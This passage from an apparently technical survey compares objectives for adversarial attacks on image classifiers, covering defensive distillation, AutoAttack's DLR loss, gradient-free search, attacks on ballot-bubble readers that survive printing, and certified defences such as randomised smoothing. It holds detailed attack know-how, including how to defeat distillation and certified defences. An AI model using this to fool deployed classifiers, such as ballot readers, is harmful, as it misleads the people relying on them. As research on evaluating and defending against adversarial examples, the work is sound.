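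This explanation fits objectives built from raw probabilities but not cross-entropy, although Carlini and Wagner apply it to both. The logarithm in cross-entropy cancels the small factor $P_t$, so a targeted attack should begin with a strong gradient and end with a weak one. Carlini and Wagner instead report an average gradient that grows, as $P_t$ does, from $2^{-20}$ near the original image to $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example.

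The paper also calls cross-entropy the worst performer, but in its table cross-entropy always succeeded, with 25% more distortion than the logit margin on random targets. Even that difference is doubtful as evidence about the objective, because the code may not have matched the printed formula for either version of cross-entropy. The formula for the shifted version takes the logarithm of $2P_t - 2$, which is never positive, so the logarithm is undefined. If the intended formula was $-\log(2P_t)$, the shifted version is cross-entropy minus a constant, which doesn't affect the gradient. The formula for the plain version appears to have a sign error.

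Under that reading, two objectives in the table differ only in whether they count all the competitors or just the runner-up. The shifted cross-entropy equals $\log(1+e^{-s}) - \log 2$, and the smoothed logit margin equals $\log(1+e^{-m}) - \log 2$. Replacing $s$ with $m$ reduced the mean distortion from 3.58 to 3.53 (about 1%) on random targets and from 6.42 to 6.20 (about 3%) on the hardest targets. Switching from raw probabilities to logarithms or logits had a far larger effect.

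### Defensive distillation

The size of the gradient became a security question with defensive distillation, a training method that seemed to cut the success of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. It adds a temperature $T$ to the softmax:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records its probabilities for the training images. The defender then trains a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 when using the second network.

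During training, the distilled network has to produce confident probabilities even though the softmax divides its logits by 100, so it learns to make the logits about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner measured the sum of the logits' absolute values, which averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one. At temperature 1, these larger logits give the predicted class a probability of almost exactly 1. If its logit exceeds the runner-up's by 500 instead of 5, the runner-up's probability is about $10^{-217}$, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient of the probabilities is also zero, so an attack that computes the probabilities and then takes their logarithm has no usable gradient.

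Carlini and Wagner repaired the older optimisation attack in two ways. They either replaced cross-entropy with their logit-based objective, which needs no exponentials, or kept cross-entropy but divided the logits by the temperature first. The second repair restores the probabilities to an ordinary range without changing the kind of objective, so comparing against the runner-up class was not essential to breaking the defence. Dividing the logits did not fix the single-step fast gradient sign method, however, and they could not explain why.

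An older attack that selects a few pixels at a time failed on distilled networks even when it worked from the logits, because it gave equal importance to every class other than the target. If changing a pixel raised the target's logit by 10 and that of the least likely class by 15, the attack rejected the pixel, even though the least likely class had no chance of becoming the prediction. Such a class does not affect the logit margin and has almost no effect on cross-entropy.

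Carlini and Wagner attacked distilled networks with the logit margin and succeeded on every image they tried. They also fooled these networks with examples crafted on undistilled ones. The direct attack needed more distortion than it did on undistilled networks. The mean L2 distance for random targets rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. But the distance on MNIST had almost no correlation with distillation temperature (−0.05) across temperatures from 1 to 100. In the original tests of the defence, raising the temperature had reduced attack success from 91% to 0.5%.

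### Dividing by the spread of the logits

A defence could in principle exploit the logit margin's dependence on scale. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed how much scale can matter by attacking a CIFAR-10 defence with 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and the attack achieved little. Dividing the logits by a constant, which does not change the predicted labels, made the same attack much more effective.

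Their remedy is the difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR. Let $w$ be the strongest wrong class, and write $z_{(1)}, z_{(2)}, z_{(3)}, \dots$ for the logits sorted from largest to smallest. The untargeted version, which the attack maximises, is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_w - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

For the photograph with logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for ship, the DLR is $(2-4)/(4-1)$, or −0.67. If every logit becomes 100 times larger, the wrong class's margin goes from −2 to −200 but the DLR stays at −0.67. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the DLR either, because the numerator and denominator are both differences. The denominator uses the third-largest logit because using the second-largest would make the ratio −1 for every correctly classified image, so the gradient would be zero. The third-largest logit also affects the direction of the search, since lowering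 it raises the ratio, which helps the attack.

For a chosen wrong class $t$, Croce and Hein use

$$\frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)}.$$

Averaging the third and fourth logits prevents the ratio from becoming constant when $t$ is in third place. The numerator compares $t$ only with the true class, so a positive value shows that the classifier is wrong but not that it outputs $t$. That is enough for AutoAttack, the collection of attacks the objective was designed for, because AutoAttack counts any error. It combines one PGD variant on the cross-entropy, another on the targeted DLR with nine different wrong classes, an attack that looks for minimal perturbations and one that uses no gradients. For all but two of the more than 50 published defences tested, which included randomised ones, AutoAttack reduced accuracy below what the original papers had reported.

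Croce and Hein's PGD variant reduced the average accuracy of 43 of these models to 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the logit margin and 48.53% with the DLR loss, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack. On individual models, the logit margin was up to 21 points weaker than the DLR loss and never more than 5 points stronger. Under an L2 budget, the differences were very small.

A more recent comparison is less favourable to the DLR. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, ran 100 steps of PGD with several objectives against 30 defended models. The DLR was slightly weaker than the plain logit margin on all 30. The margin beat cross-entropy on 18 models and lost to it by at most one percentage point on the other 12. On 17 of the 18, it won by between 0.3 and 2.7 points. The eighteenth model still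 classified 79.12% of the images correctly under the cross-entropy attack, but only 40.07% under the margin attack. Croce and Hein had found vanishing gradients in that model, so the large gain reflects saturation and the small ones are more typical.

Yu and colleagues trace the weakness of cross-entropy to relative rounding error. Rounding can change a number by up to a roughly fixed amount, so the relative error can be larger when the true gradient is smaller. If an attack multiplies every logit by $c$ before the softmax, then once a targeted attack has succeeded, the main term of the gradient is proportional to $c(1-P_t^{(c)})$, where $P_t^{(c)}$ is the target's probability after the multiplication. This product is small when $c is very small, and also when $c$ is very large, because $P_t^{(c)}$ then approaches 1. With two classes, the product is largest when the target's rescaled logit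 exceeds the other by about 1.28, which gives the target a probability of about 0.78. Yu and colleagues recompute the best scale at every step, using separate formulas for targeted and untargeted attacks before and after success.

Cross-entropy with this rescaling outperformed the plain logit margin on 29 of the 30 models. On the strongest CIFAR-10 defence in the comparison, it reduced accuracy to 65.95%, compared with 66.70% for the margin, 67.96% for ordinary cross-entropy and 65.87% for AutoAttack, which needs far more computation. Better precision may not be the only reason, because rescaling also spreads weight over more classes. If the logits are 40 for the true class and 20 and 10 for two wrong ones, an untargeted cross-entropy attack gives the weaker wrong class only 0.005% of the weight it puts on raising wrong classes. Dividing the logits by 20, the true class's lead over the runner-up,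 increases that share to 38%. The experiments do not separate the two effects. Either way, an attacker can correct most of the weakness of cross-entropy without switching to a margin.

### When the margin points the wrong way

The gradient of the logit margin depends on only one competitor at a time, so it changes abruptly when another class becomes the runner-up. Suppose two competing classes have logits $x_1$ and $-x_1$, where $x_1$ is a pixel's deviation from some reference value. The target's margin is largest when $x_1$ is zero and the competitors are tied. From $x_1 = 0.05$, a margin attack with a step of 0.1 times the gradient moves the pixel to −0.05, where the other class is the runner-up, and then back again. The softened margin depends on both competitors, and its slope at $x_1 = 0.05$ is only 0.05, so the same step size moves the pixel by 0.005 towards zero. This advantage disappears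 with signed steps, because taking the sign turns even a slope of 0.05 into a full step.

A more serious problem arises when raising one logit and lowering another require opposite changes to the image. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an untargeted attack on a classifier with one input and two classes. The input starts at 0 and can change by at most 2 in either direction. Near the start, increasing the input lowers the true class's logit steeply, while decreasing it raises the wrong class's logit gently. The steep slope outweighs the gentle one, so the attack moves to +2, where the classifier is still right. An attack on the wrong class's logit alone would have moved towards −2 and found an adversarial example.

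Ma and colleagues tested whether this happens in real networks by running 20 steps of PGD on defended CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 8/255. On a model with standard adversarial training, the full margin worked better than either of its two terms. On four other defences, raising only the strongest wrong class's logit worked better than the full margin. Their own attack starts with one term, alternating between the two across restarts, and then switches to the full margin. On 6 of 17 defences, it lowered measured accuracy by more than 2 points compared with the best other single attack. They identify label smoothing, a training method that discourages fully confident outputs, as a major cause.

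These failures are not a reason to prefer cross-entropy. In the two-class illustration, its gradient is a positive multiple of the margin's, so following it leads to the same wrong end of the interval. On the affected networks, cross-entropy performed about as well as lowering the true class's logit alone, which was the less useful of the margin's two terms. The margin still has the right maximum in these cases, but a search that follows the local slope does not reach it.

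### The probability gap in stages

The probability gap, meaning the probability of the strongest wrong class minus that of the true class, did badly in Carlini and Wagner's comparison, but an attack based on it later outperformed margin attacks. This untargeted attack, which Liu and colleagues call sequential difference maximization, works in stages because they consider the gap too hard to maximise in one go. The first stage only lowers the true class's probability. Each later stage maximises a ratio with the gap in the numerator and also pushes down one more competing class, so that the probability this class loses can go to the strongest wrong class. A run of 1,000 steps consists of five cycles, each with five stages of 40 steps.

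This attack reached an error rate of 53.30% on a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, at an L∞ budget of 8/255. PGD on the cross-entropy reached 49.15% and a margin attack 52.62%. On a second network, trained with MART, the three attacks reached 52.35%, 45.91% and 48.16%, in the same order. Across all their tests, Liu and colleagues report an average advantage of 3.49 points over PGD and 1.57 over Croce and Hein's PGD variant with the DLR.

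The small gradients that made the gap fail as an objective on MNIST matter less here for two reasons. Liu and colleagues take signed steps within a fixed budget, so the objective does not compete with a distance term. Adversarially trained networks also tend to be less confident, and the gap is steepest at moderate probabilities, such as the roughly 30% given to the true class in the earlier example. The gain may not come from the gap itself, because the attack also changes the number of restarts and the order in which it suppresses the competing classes. Liu and colleagues do not compare it with a logit-margin attack that uses the same stages.

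### Searching without gradients

Attacks that use a model's output probabilities but not its weights have no gradient to saturate, so they help show what difference between objectives remains without gradient saturation. Square Attack, the gradient-free member of AutoAttack, changes a random square of the image and keeps the change if the objective improves. It uses the logit margin by default. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, compared that version with a cross-entropy version, which only lowers the true class's log-probability. On a 1,000-class ResNet-50, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and at most 15,000 steps, the margin version succeeded on 98.7% of images and the cross-entropy version on 85.0%.

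Tariolle and Yger attribute the difference to the cross-entropy version drifting between wrong classes. It accepts any change that takes probability from the true class, even if successive changes favour different wrong classes. To test this, they ran the attack briefly without a target, then fixed the leading wrong class as the target for the rest of the run. The success rate rose to 98.0%, close to that of the margin version. The same procedure did not improve the margin version, since the margin is already measured against the strongest wrong class.

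The choice of class affects how often the attack succeeds. In a related test with 10,000 steps, the cross-entropy version succeeded on 81% of images with no target and 53% with a random target. The effect also depends on the model. Both versions, with and without a fixed target, reached 100% on the other four standard networks. On two adversarially trained networks, fixing a target made no significant difference, because for almost every image the attack either succeeded within 100 steps or never succeeded.

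A targeted attack's target class is fixed from the start, so its cross-entropy objective does not cause this kind of drift. Some recent attacks therefore use different objectives for the two cases. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2026) uses the logit margin for untargeted attacks and the target's log-probability for targeted ones.

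### Two classes on a ballot

When a classifier has only two classes, there is only one wrong class, so attack objectives cannot differ in which runner-up they target. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, attacked two-class models that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. Because the attacks take signed steps, any difference in results between cross-entropy and the logit margin must come from numerical effects.

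The models were undefended, but many were so confident that their gradients vanished. A ResNet-20 trained on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles gave a zero cross-entropy gradient at the attack's first step on all 1,000 test images. Mahmood and colleagues worked through one filled bubble by hand, for which a ResNet-20 gave logits of 49.218 for "mark" and −48.582 for "blank". The probability of "blank" was about $3 \times 10^{-43}$, which is below the normal range of 32-bit floating-point numbers, and it became zero. A similar-looking bubble with logits of 18.516 and −18.059 gave a probability of $1.3 \times 10^{-16}$ and a usable gradient.

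They then ran Croce and Hein's PGD variant with cross-entropy and with the DLR loss. With only two classes there is no third logit, so they dropped the DLR's denominator, which leaves the logit margin. The table shows the remaining accuracy of models trained on a harder dataset with ambiguous marks. A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the whole image, so a working attack should reduce accuracy to zero.

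| Model | Cross-entropy, 8/255 | Margin, 8/255 | Cross-entropy, 255/255 | Margin, 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier (SVM) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Small convolutional network | 82.5% | 82.4% | 50.0% | 0% |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 100% | 45.3% | 0% |
| ResNet-20 | 30.4% | 0% | 64.4% | 0% |
| CaiT (transformer) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Twins (transformer) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The margin and cross-entropy objectives gave the same accuracy at every budget on the linear classifier, where no gradient vanished in the tests on ordinary bubbles. Their results differed widely on the convolutional networks, and on the ResNet-20 a larger budget even made the cross-entropy attack weaker. This is unusually clear evidence that the margin helps by keeping the gradient usable, because it has no other advantage when there are only two classes.

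Mahmood and colleagues also printed adversarial versions of 500 empty bubbles on a laser printer, scanned the pages and passed the scans through a denoising network before classification. The attack was static, meaning it accounted for neither the printing nor the denoiser. At a budget of 16/255, which they judged imperceptible on paper, every model read all 500 digital images as marked. After printing and scanning, the linear classifier still misread all of them, CaiT 86.4%, Twins 15.6% and the ResNet-20 3.8%. VGG-16 and the small convolutional network misread none. The linear classifier's figure is somewhat inflated, because it also misread 15.2% of the unaltered bubbles after printing.

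Raising the budget fourfold, to 64/255, increased the share only to 16.4% for Twins and 19.6% for the ResNet-20, and the small convolutional network still made no errors. The printed tests used only the margin objective, so they don't show whether cross-entropy examples would have survived less often. But an attack can raise the margin throughout its run and succeed on every digital image, yet produce no examples that survive printing, scanning and denoising.

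## Why a larger margin can absorb a transformation, and when it cannot

A logit margin is a difference between two scores, while noise, blur and compression change pixels. The protection a margin of 5 gives therefore depends on which pixel changes the processing makes and how quickly the margin falls as the pixels change. Both can be calculated exactly for a linear classifier, and the results partly carry over to neural networks.

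### Distance and noise in a linear classifier

Suppose a classifier has two classes and its margin towards the target is $m(x) = w^\top x + b$. The gradient $\nabla m$ is then $w$ at every image. The shortest way to lose the target label is to move straight against the gradient, which lowers the margin by $\lVert w \rVert$ per unit of L2 distance. The boundary therefore lies at a distance of

$$\frac{m}{\lVert \nabla m \rVert}.$$

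Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every pixel value. These amounts partly cancel, so the margin changes by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation $\sigma \lVert \nabla m \rVert$. The label flips when the change is below $-m$, which happens with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma \lVert \nabla m \rVert}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, derive an equivalent formula for the probability that the label stays the same.

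If every weight in the first section's linear model, which has 3,072 inputs, has size 0.05, the gradient's length is 2.77. Noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 then changes the margin by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.087. An adversarial example that has barely crossed the boundary, with a margin of 0.1, loses its label 12.5% of the time, compared with 0.03% at a margin of 0.3. A small increase in the margin therefore makes an adversarial example much more likely to survive random noise, which is the sound part of the argument for margin-based attacks.

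A margin of 4.8 in the same model puts the boundary 1.74 away. Noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 also has a typical length of 1.74, but it would almost never flip the label because nearly all of that length runs parallel to the boundary. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the error rate in noise to infer the distance to the nearest error. If a linear model misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image at $\sigma = 0.1$, the nearest error is 0.23 from the image, while a typical noisy copy is 5.54 from it. Surviving noise is therefore weak evidence that an example would survive a much smaller change in an unfavourable direction.

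With more than two classes, the target class has a boundary with each of the others, and the nearest boundary may not be the one with the runner-up. Suppose the target's logit leads the runner-up's by 2 and a third class's by 3, and the gradients of those leads have lengths 4 and 10. Dividing each lead by its gradient length gives a distance of 0.5 to the runner-up's boundary and 0.3 to the third class's. An attack that maximises the logit margin would try to increase the lead over the runner-up, even though the third class's boundary is closer.

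### A guaranteed radius for networks

In a neural network the gradient changes from image to image, so dividing the margin by the gradient at one point gives only an estimate of the distance. A guarantee needs a limit on how steep the margin can get nearby. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, obtain one by adding up the gradient along the path from the image to any altered version. If the lead over class $j$ never changes faster than $G_j$ per unit of distance within a radius $R$, the target keeps its label for every change smaller than

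$$\min\left(R,\; \min_{j \neq t} \frac{z_t - z_j}{G_j}\right).$$

If the smallest lead is 5 and no lead changes by more than 10 per unit of distance within a radius of 1, no change to the input smaller than 0.5 can flip the label. If the limit is 2 instead of 10, 5 / 2 gives 2.5, but the guarantee extends only to 1 because the limit holds only within that radius. The guarantee equals the distance to the nearest boundary for linear classifiers, but it is only a lower bound for others, whose nearest boundary may be much further away.

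Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, use a cruder limit that is easier to compute. A network's Lipschitz constant $L$ is the most that its logit vector can move per unit of change in the input. The difference between two logits can move at most $\sqrt{2}$ times as far as the vector does, so no input change smaller than $m/(\sqrt{2}L)$ can alter the label. Multiplying the constants of successive layers gives an upper bound on $L$ that is quick to compute but can be much too large. On an ordinary small network, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that their calculated constant was 39.9 times too large. Using one constant for all images instead of a local one reduced the guaranteed radius by another factor of 1.13, and the local guarantee was 1.82 times smaller than the smallest adversarial perturbation they found. Together, these factors made the guaranteed radius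 about 1/80 of the distance at which an attack succeeded.

These bounds also do not imply that an example with a larger margin is safer. Suppose the margin can change by at most 10 per unit of distance. One image could have a margin of 8 at a distance of 1 from the boundary, and another a margin of 5 at a distance of 2. Both satisfy the limit, but the image with the smaller margin is twice as far from the boundary.

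Whether logit margins rank images by their distance to the boundary therefore has to be measured. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) estimated this distance for a range of adversarially trained networks, using 10,000 test images for each, and compared the two rankings. The correlation was strong for most networks, reaching 0.86, but weaker for two CIFAR-10 networks. Both had been trained with methods meant to push the boundary away from each image, one of them the method of Ding and colleagues.

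This is good evidence that margins carry information about distance, but it comes from clean images. An attack that maximises the margin may find images where the margin is large because the network is steep there. The correlation could be weaker among such images, which Ngnawé and colleagues do not test in their main experiments.

Ford and colleagues found that ordinary networks also behave roughly like linear ones. For most test images, the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find was close to what the linear formula predicts from the error rate in noise. Individual images can depart from this prediction. Under noise with $\sigma = 0.08$, an ImageNet photograph of a panda was labeled "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts a "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.246. PGD found one at 0.189, but an untargeted attack found a different error,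 "indri", at 0.024.

### Logits have no fixed unit

Rescaling a network's logits multiplies the margin and its gradient by the same factor, so the distance $m/\lVert\nabla m\rVert$ and the probability of a flip under noise do not change. With a factor of 100, an adversarial example with a margin of 500 on the rescaled network is no harder to undo than one with a margin of 5 on the original. In practice, this kind of rescaling occurs in distilled networks.

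The factor need not be the same for every image. If we multiply all the logits of one image by 2 and all those of another by 50, with the factor varying smoothly in between, every image keeps its label, so no boundary moves, but the margins can rank the images in a different order. Training may produce margins that track distance to the boundary, as it did in most of the networks that Ngnawé and colleagues tested, but the labels alone do not guarantee it.

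### Noise and filters do different damage

Luo and colleagues aim to maximise an adversarial example's noise tolerance, and they count compression, resizing and smoothing among the disturbances it should tolerate. Random noise is independent of the perturbation, so it is as likely to increase the target's margin as to reduce it. But a smoothing filter removes fine detail, and the perturbation may consist largely of fine detail. In that case, smoothing consistently shifts the margin back towards the original label.

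A simple model shows how much more margin this demands. Suppose the clean image has a margin of −10 towards the target. The attack has a confidence setting, $\kappa$, which is the logit margin it must reach before its objective stops rewarding further gains. When the attack reaches $\kappa$, the perturbation has raised the margin by $10 + \kappa$. Now let a filter keep a fraction $\rho$ of that rise and leave the clean image's own margin alone. The margin after filtering is

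$$-10 + \rho\,(10 + \kappa),$$

so the example survives only if $\rho(10+\kappa)$ exceeds 10.

| Fraction of the effect kept (ρ) | Confidence setting needed (κ) | Perturbation length, relative to the shortest that succeeds without a filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | above 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.75 | above 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | above 10 | 2 |
| 0.25 | above 30 | 4 |
| 0.1 | above 90 | 10 |

A minimal perturbation corresponds to a $\kappa$ of about zero, so it fails for practically any $\rho$ below 1. The threshold also depends on the clean margin, which reflects how strongly the classifier favored its original label. An image that starts at −20 needs a $\kappa$ above 20 at $\rho = 0.5$. If every logit were 100 times larger, the same image would start at −2,000 and need a $\kappa$ above 2,000, so $\kappa$ can only be interpreted alongside the clean margin. Thresholds measured in experiments with real filters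 differ by network and dataset.

The last column assumes a linear classifier and an attack that keeps pushing in the same direction. Under those assumptions, only a longer perturbation can increase the margin and help the adversarial example survive the transformation, so switching objectives could not help at a fixed length.

Changing the perturbation can also help, even at a fixed length, because $\rho$ depends on the perturbation as well as the filter. Suppose the margin rises by 1 per unit of coarse pattern and by 3 per unit of fine pattern, and a blur removes the fine pattern completely. Both attacks below use a perturbation of length 12 on the image whose margin starts at −10.

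| Perturbation | Margin before the blur | Margin after the blur |
|---|---|---|
| Steepest direction, mostly fine pattern | 27.9 | −6.2 |
| Coarse pattern only | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A perturbation in the steepest direction, which is a fine pattern, fools the classifier by a wide margin before the blur but fails after it. Any objective that maximises the margin on the unprocessed image favours this pattern. Kurakin and colleagues explain their photograph experiment in a similar way.

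Real processing usually combines both kinds of damage. If rounding errors or sensor noise also shift the margin randomly, with a standard deviation of 2, the example survives with probability $\Phi\big((\rho(10+\kappa) - 10)/2\big)$. At $\rho = 0.5$, this gives 50% for a $\kappa$ of 10, 69% for 12 and 93% for 16, so the survival rate rises gradually with the margin.

### Where curvature breaks the model

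The model assumes that keeping half of the perturbation keeps half of its effect. That holds if the margin rises in a straight line between the clean image and the adversarial one, which is close to what Carlini and Wagner reported for the target's logit. But the margin can also rise unevenly. Suppose it stays at −10 for the first 60% of the way and then climbs to 20. The model predicts a margin of 5 for an image halfway along, so the attack should survive, but the actual margin is −10. If the margin instead climbs to 20 in the first 40% of the way and then levels off, an image halfway along still has a margin of 20.

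This problem comes from curvature in the logits; competition between several classes alone does not cause it. If every logit changes linearly, the target's lead over its strongest rival is the minimum of several linear functions, so it never falls below the straight line joining its end points. In that case the model underestimates the lead, if anything.

Most filters also move the image off the line between the original photograph and the adversarial example. A blur, for example, removes only some parts of the perturbation and also alters the photograph itself. The filtered image may therefore lie in a region the attack never searched, where the margin and gradient at the adversarial example are of little use for predicting the model's output.

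### Compressing before or after the attack

*Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (Evans, Jandu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two possible orders of compression and attack. In one, the attacker alters the image before JPEG compression, as when someone uploads an adversarial image to a website that compresses it. In the other, the attacker alters the image after compression, so no later step removes any of the perturbation and $\rho$ is 1 in the model.

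On a ResNet-18 trained on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset, the single-step fast gradient sign method cut accuracy from 79.26% to 23.38%. Compressing the attacked images raised it to 45.86%, recovering about 40% of the lost accuracy. When the images were compressed before the attack instead, accuracy after the attack was 8.46%.

Evans and colleagues attribute the low figure to "decision space reduction", their term for compression shrinking the region around an image in which the classifier gives the right label. They sampled a flat grid of altered images around each of 100 correctly classified ones and compressed every sample before classifying it. As the JPEG quality fell from 95 to 10, the true class covered less of the grid and its average margin dropped. A filter may therefore help an attacker by weakening the original class, even if it also removes some of the perturbation. If compression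 alone moved the clean margin in the model from −10 to −6, a $\kappa$ above 2 would be enough at $\rho = 0.5$.

The size of this amplification is uncertain because the reported budgets conflict. For the attack without compression, one table lists an accuracy of 10.03% at a budget of 0.03, another lists the same accuracy at 0.06, and the text gives 23.4% at 0.03. The table that varies the budget is the most useful because it lists both attacks at each budget.

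| Budget (L∞) | Attack on the original image | Attack on the compressed image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42.10% | 38.20% |
| 0.04 | 22.80% | 19.50% |
| 0.06 | 10.03% | 8.46% |
| 0.08 | 4.50% | 3.80% |

At equal budgets, compressing before the attack lowers accuracy by 0.7 to 3.9 points. This drop shrinks as the budget grows, although the text describes it as growing. Compression alone may cause some of the drop. On ImageNet, JPEG at quality 25 reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.10% to 66.29% without any attack. The large gap between 45.86% and 8.46% therefore seems to come mostly from what compression removes when it follows the attack.

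The paper's theoretical argument has its inequality the wrong way round. Its Proposition 1 gives the distance $r$ to the boundary for a compression step $C$ followed by a classifier $f$ as

$$r \leq \frac{m(C(x))}{L_f L_C},$$

where $L_f$ and $L_C$ are their Lipschitz constants. The proof sketch argues that a change of size $\lVert\delta\rVert$ moves the logits by at most $L_f L_C \lVert\delta\rVert$, and that this must exceed the margin to flip the label. The distance is therefore at least $m/(L_f L_C)$, apart from the factor of $\sqrt{2}$ in Tsuzuku and colleagues' version. A classifier that gives every image the same logits shows that the printed direction cannot be right, since its label never changes and $r$ is infinite. With the direction corrected, a smaller margin after compression weakens the guarantee but does not prove that the boundary has come closer.

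JPEG does not fit the assumption of a Lipschitz constant either. It rounds the strength of each pattern in the image to a fixed set of levels, so a tiny change can make one value jump to the next level, while a slightly larger change elsewhere disappears.

### A radius based on votes under noise

Randomised smoothing is a defence that avoids logits and Lipschitz constants. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Let $p_A$ be the share of noisy copies that get the winning label and $p_B$ the share for the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier's label cannot change within an L2 distance of

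$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. The proof looks for the classifier that fits the two shares and is easiest to fool, and finds that with two classes it is a linear one whose boundary faces the perturbation directly. If the underlying classifier is itself linear and has two classes, $R$ equals the true distance $m/\lVert\nabla m\rVert$.

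This radius depends on the winner's lead over the runner-up, but $p_A$ and $p_B$ are shares of votes, not softmax probabilities. Multiplying the logits by 100 changes no votes, so $R$ is a distance in pixel space that does not depend on the scale of the logits. For example, suppose $\sigma = 0.5$ and the winner among ten classes gets 60% of the votes. $R$ is 0.49 if the other nine classes share the rest evenly, but only 0.14 if one of them gets 38%.

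In practice, Cohen and colleagues ignore this difference. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for $p_A$ that holds with 99.9% confidence. They then assume the worst case, in which one rival class gets all the remaining votes, and report a radius of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, or abstain if $p_A$ is not above one half. Both examples would get a radius of about 0.13. Even if all 100,000 copies are classified the same way, the radius cannot exceed about $4\sigma$.

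The theorem does not assume that the label is right, so it also applies to adversarial images. If the smoothed classifier labels an image of a cat as a ship with a radius of 0.5, the label stays the same under any further change smaller than 0.5. Ordinary processing can change an image far more than this. The image quality that Evans and colleagues report for JPEG at quality 25 on ImageNet corresponds to an L2 change of roughly 13 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. An adversarial example may survive that compression, but a certificate with a radius near 1 does not guarantee it.

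### Wrong labels with large certificates

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) designed the Shadow Attack in *Breaking certified defenses* to produce wrong labels with large certified radii. The attack lowers the cross-entropy of a wrong class, averaged over 400 noisy copies of the image, so that the classifier assigns most copies to that class. On CIFAR-10 it tries every wrong class and keeps the best result. It penalises rough patterns, large shifts in average colour and differences between the colour channels, rather than imposing a small L2 or L∞ budget. The result is a smooth lightening or darkening that a person may overlook, although its L2 length exceeds the certified radius.

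The table compares mean certified radii for natural images and for Shadow Attack images.

| Dataset | Noise level σ | Natural images | Shadow Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

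On CIFAR-10, the wrong labels have the larger radius at every noise level. Ghiasi and colleagues say this is true of their attack in general, but on ImageNet it holds only at the lowest noise level, and barely. They tried only ten target classes on ImageNet because attacking all 999 wrong ones would have taken too long, so a more thorough search might have done better.

The certificates remain true. They guarantee that the label is constant near the image the classifier received, but a large radius does not show that the label is correct. The attack's method matters more than the spoofing for the choice of objective. The attack has no explicit margin term, and gets its lead under noise by including the noise in the optimisation and using a large, smooth perturbation.

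A second experiment shows that the choice of objective can matter too. Networks trained with CROWN-IBP, another certified defence, have calculated limits on how far any perturbation within an L∞ budget can move their outputs. An image is certified if those limits rule out a change of label. Ghiasi and colleagues replaced plain cross-entropy in the attack with the training loss that rewards tight limits. At a budget of 8/255, nine small networks gave certified wrong labels to 33% of the attacked images on average and certified right labels to only 28% of natural ones. The attack failed about one and a half times as often with plain cross-entropy. The training loss rewards a lead that holds throughout the neighbourhood of the image, which is a stronger requirement than a large margin at one point.

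### Regions that contain only adversarial examples

Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, apply that requirement directly. Instead of one adversarial image, their method, PARADE, produces a whole region of images and proves that the classifier gives the target label to each of them. For changes in pixel intensity it works as follows:

1. Collect thousands of ordinary adversarial examples for one image and one target class, and fit a box around them by recording the lowest and highest value of every pixel.
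2. Run a verifier, a program that calculates a lower limit on the target's logit minus each other class's logit over the entire box.
3. If all these limits are positive, stop, because every image in the box is adversarial.
4. Otherwise, trim the box where the limit is worst while keeping the total width of its sides as large as possible, and return to step 2.

Step 3 applies a logit-margin condition to every point of the box at once. Trimming each side separately reduces failures: PARADE, which does this, failed on one of 194 boxes, while a simpler version that shrinks all sides by the same amount failed on 53.

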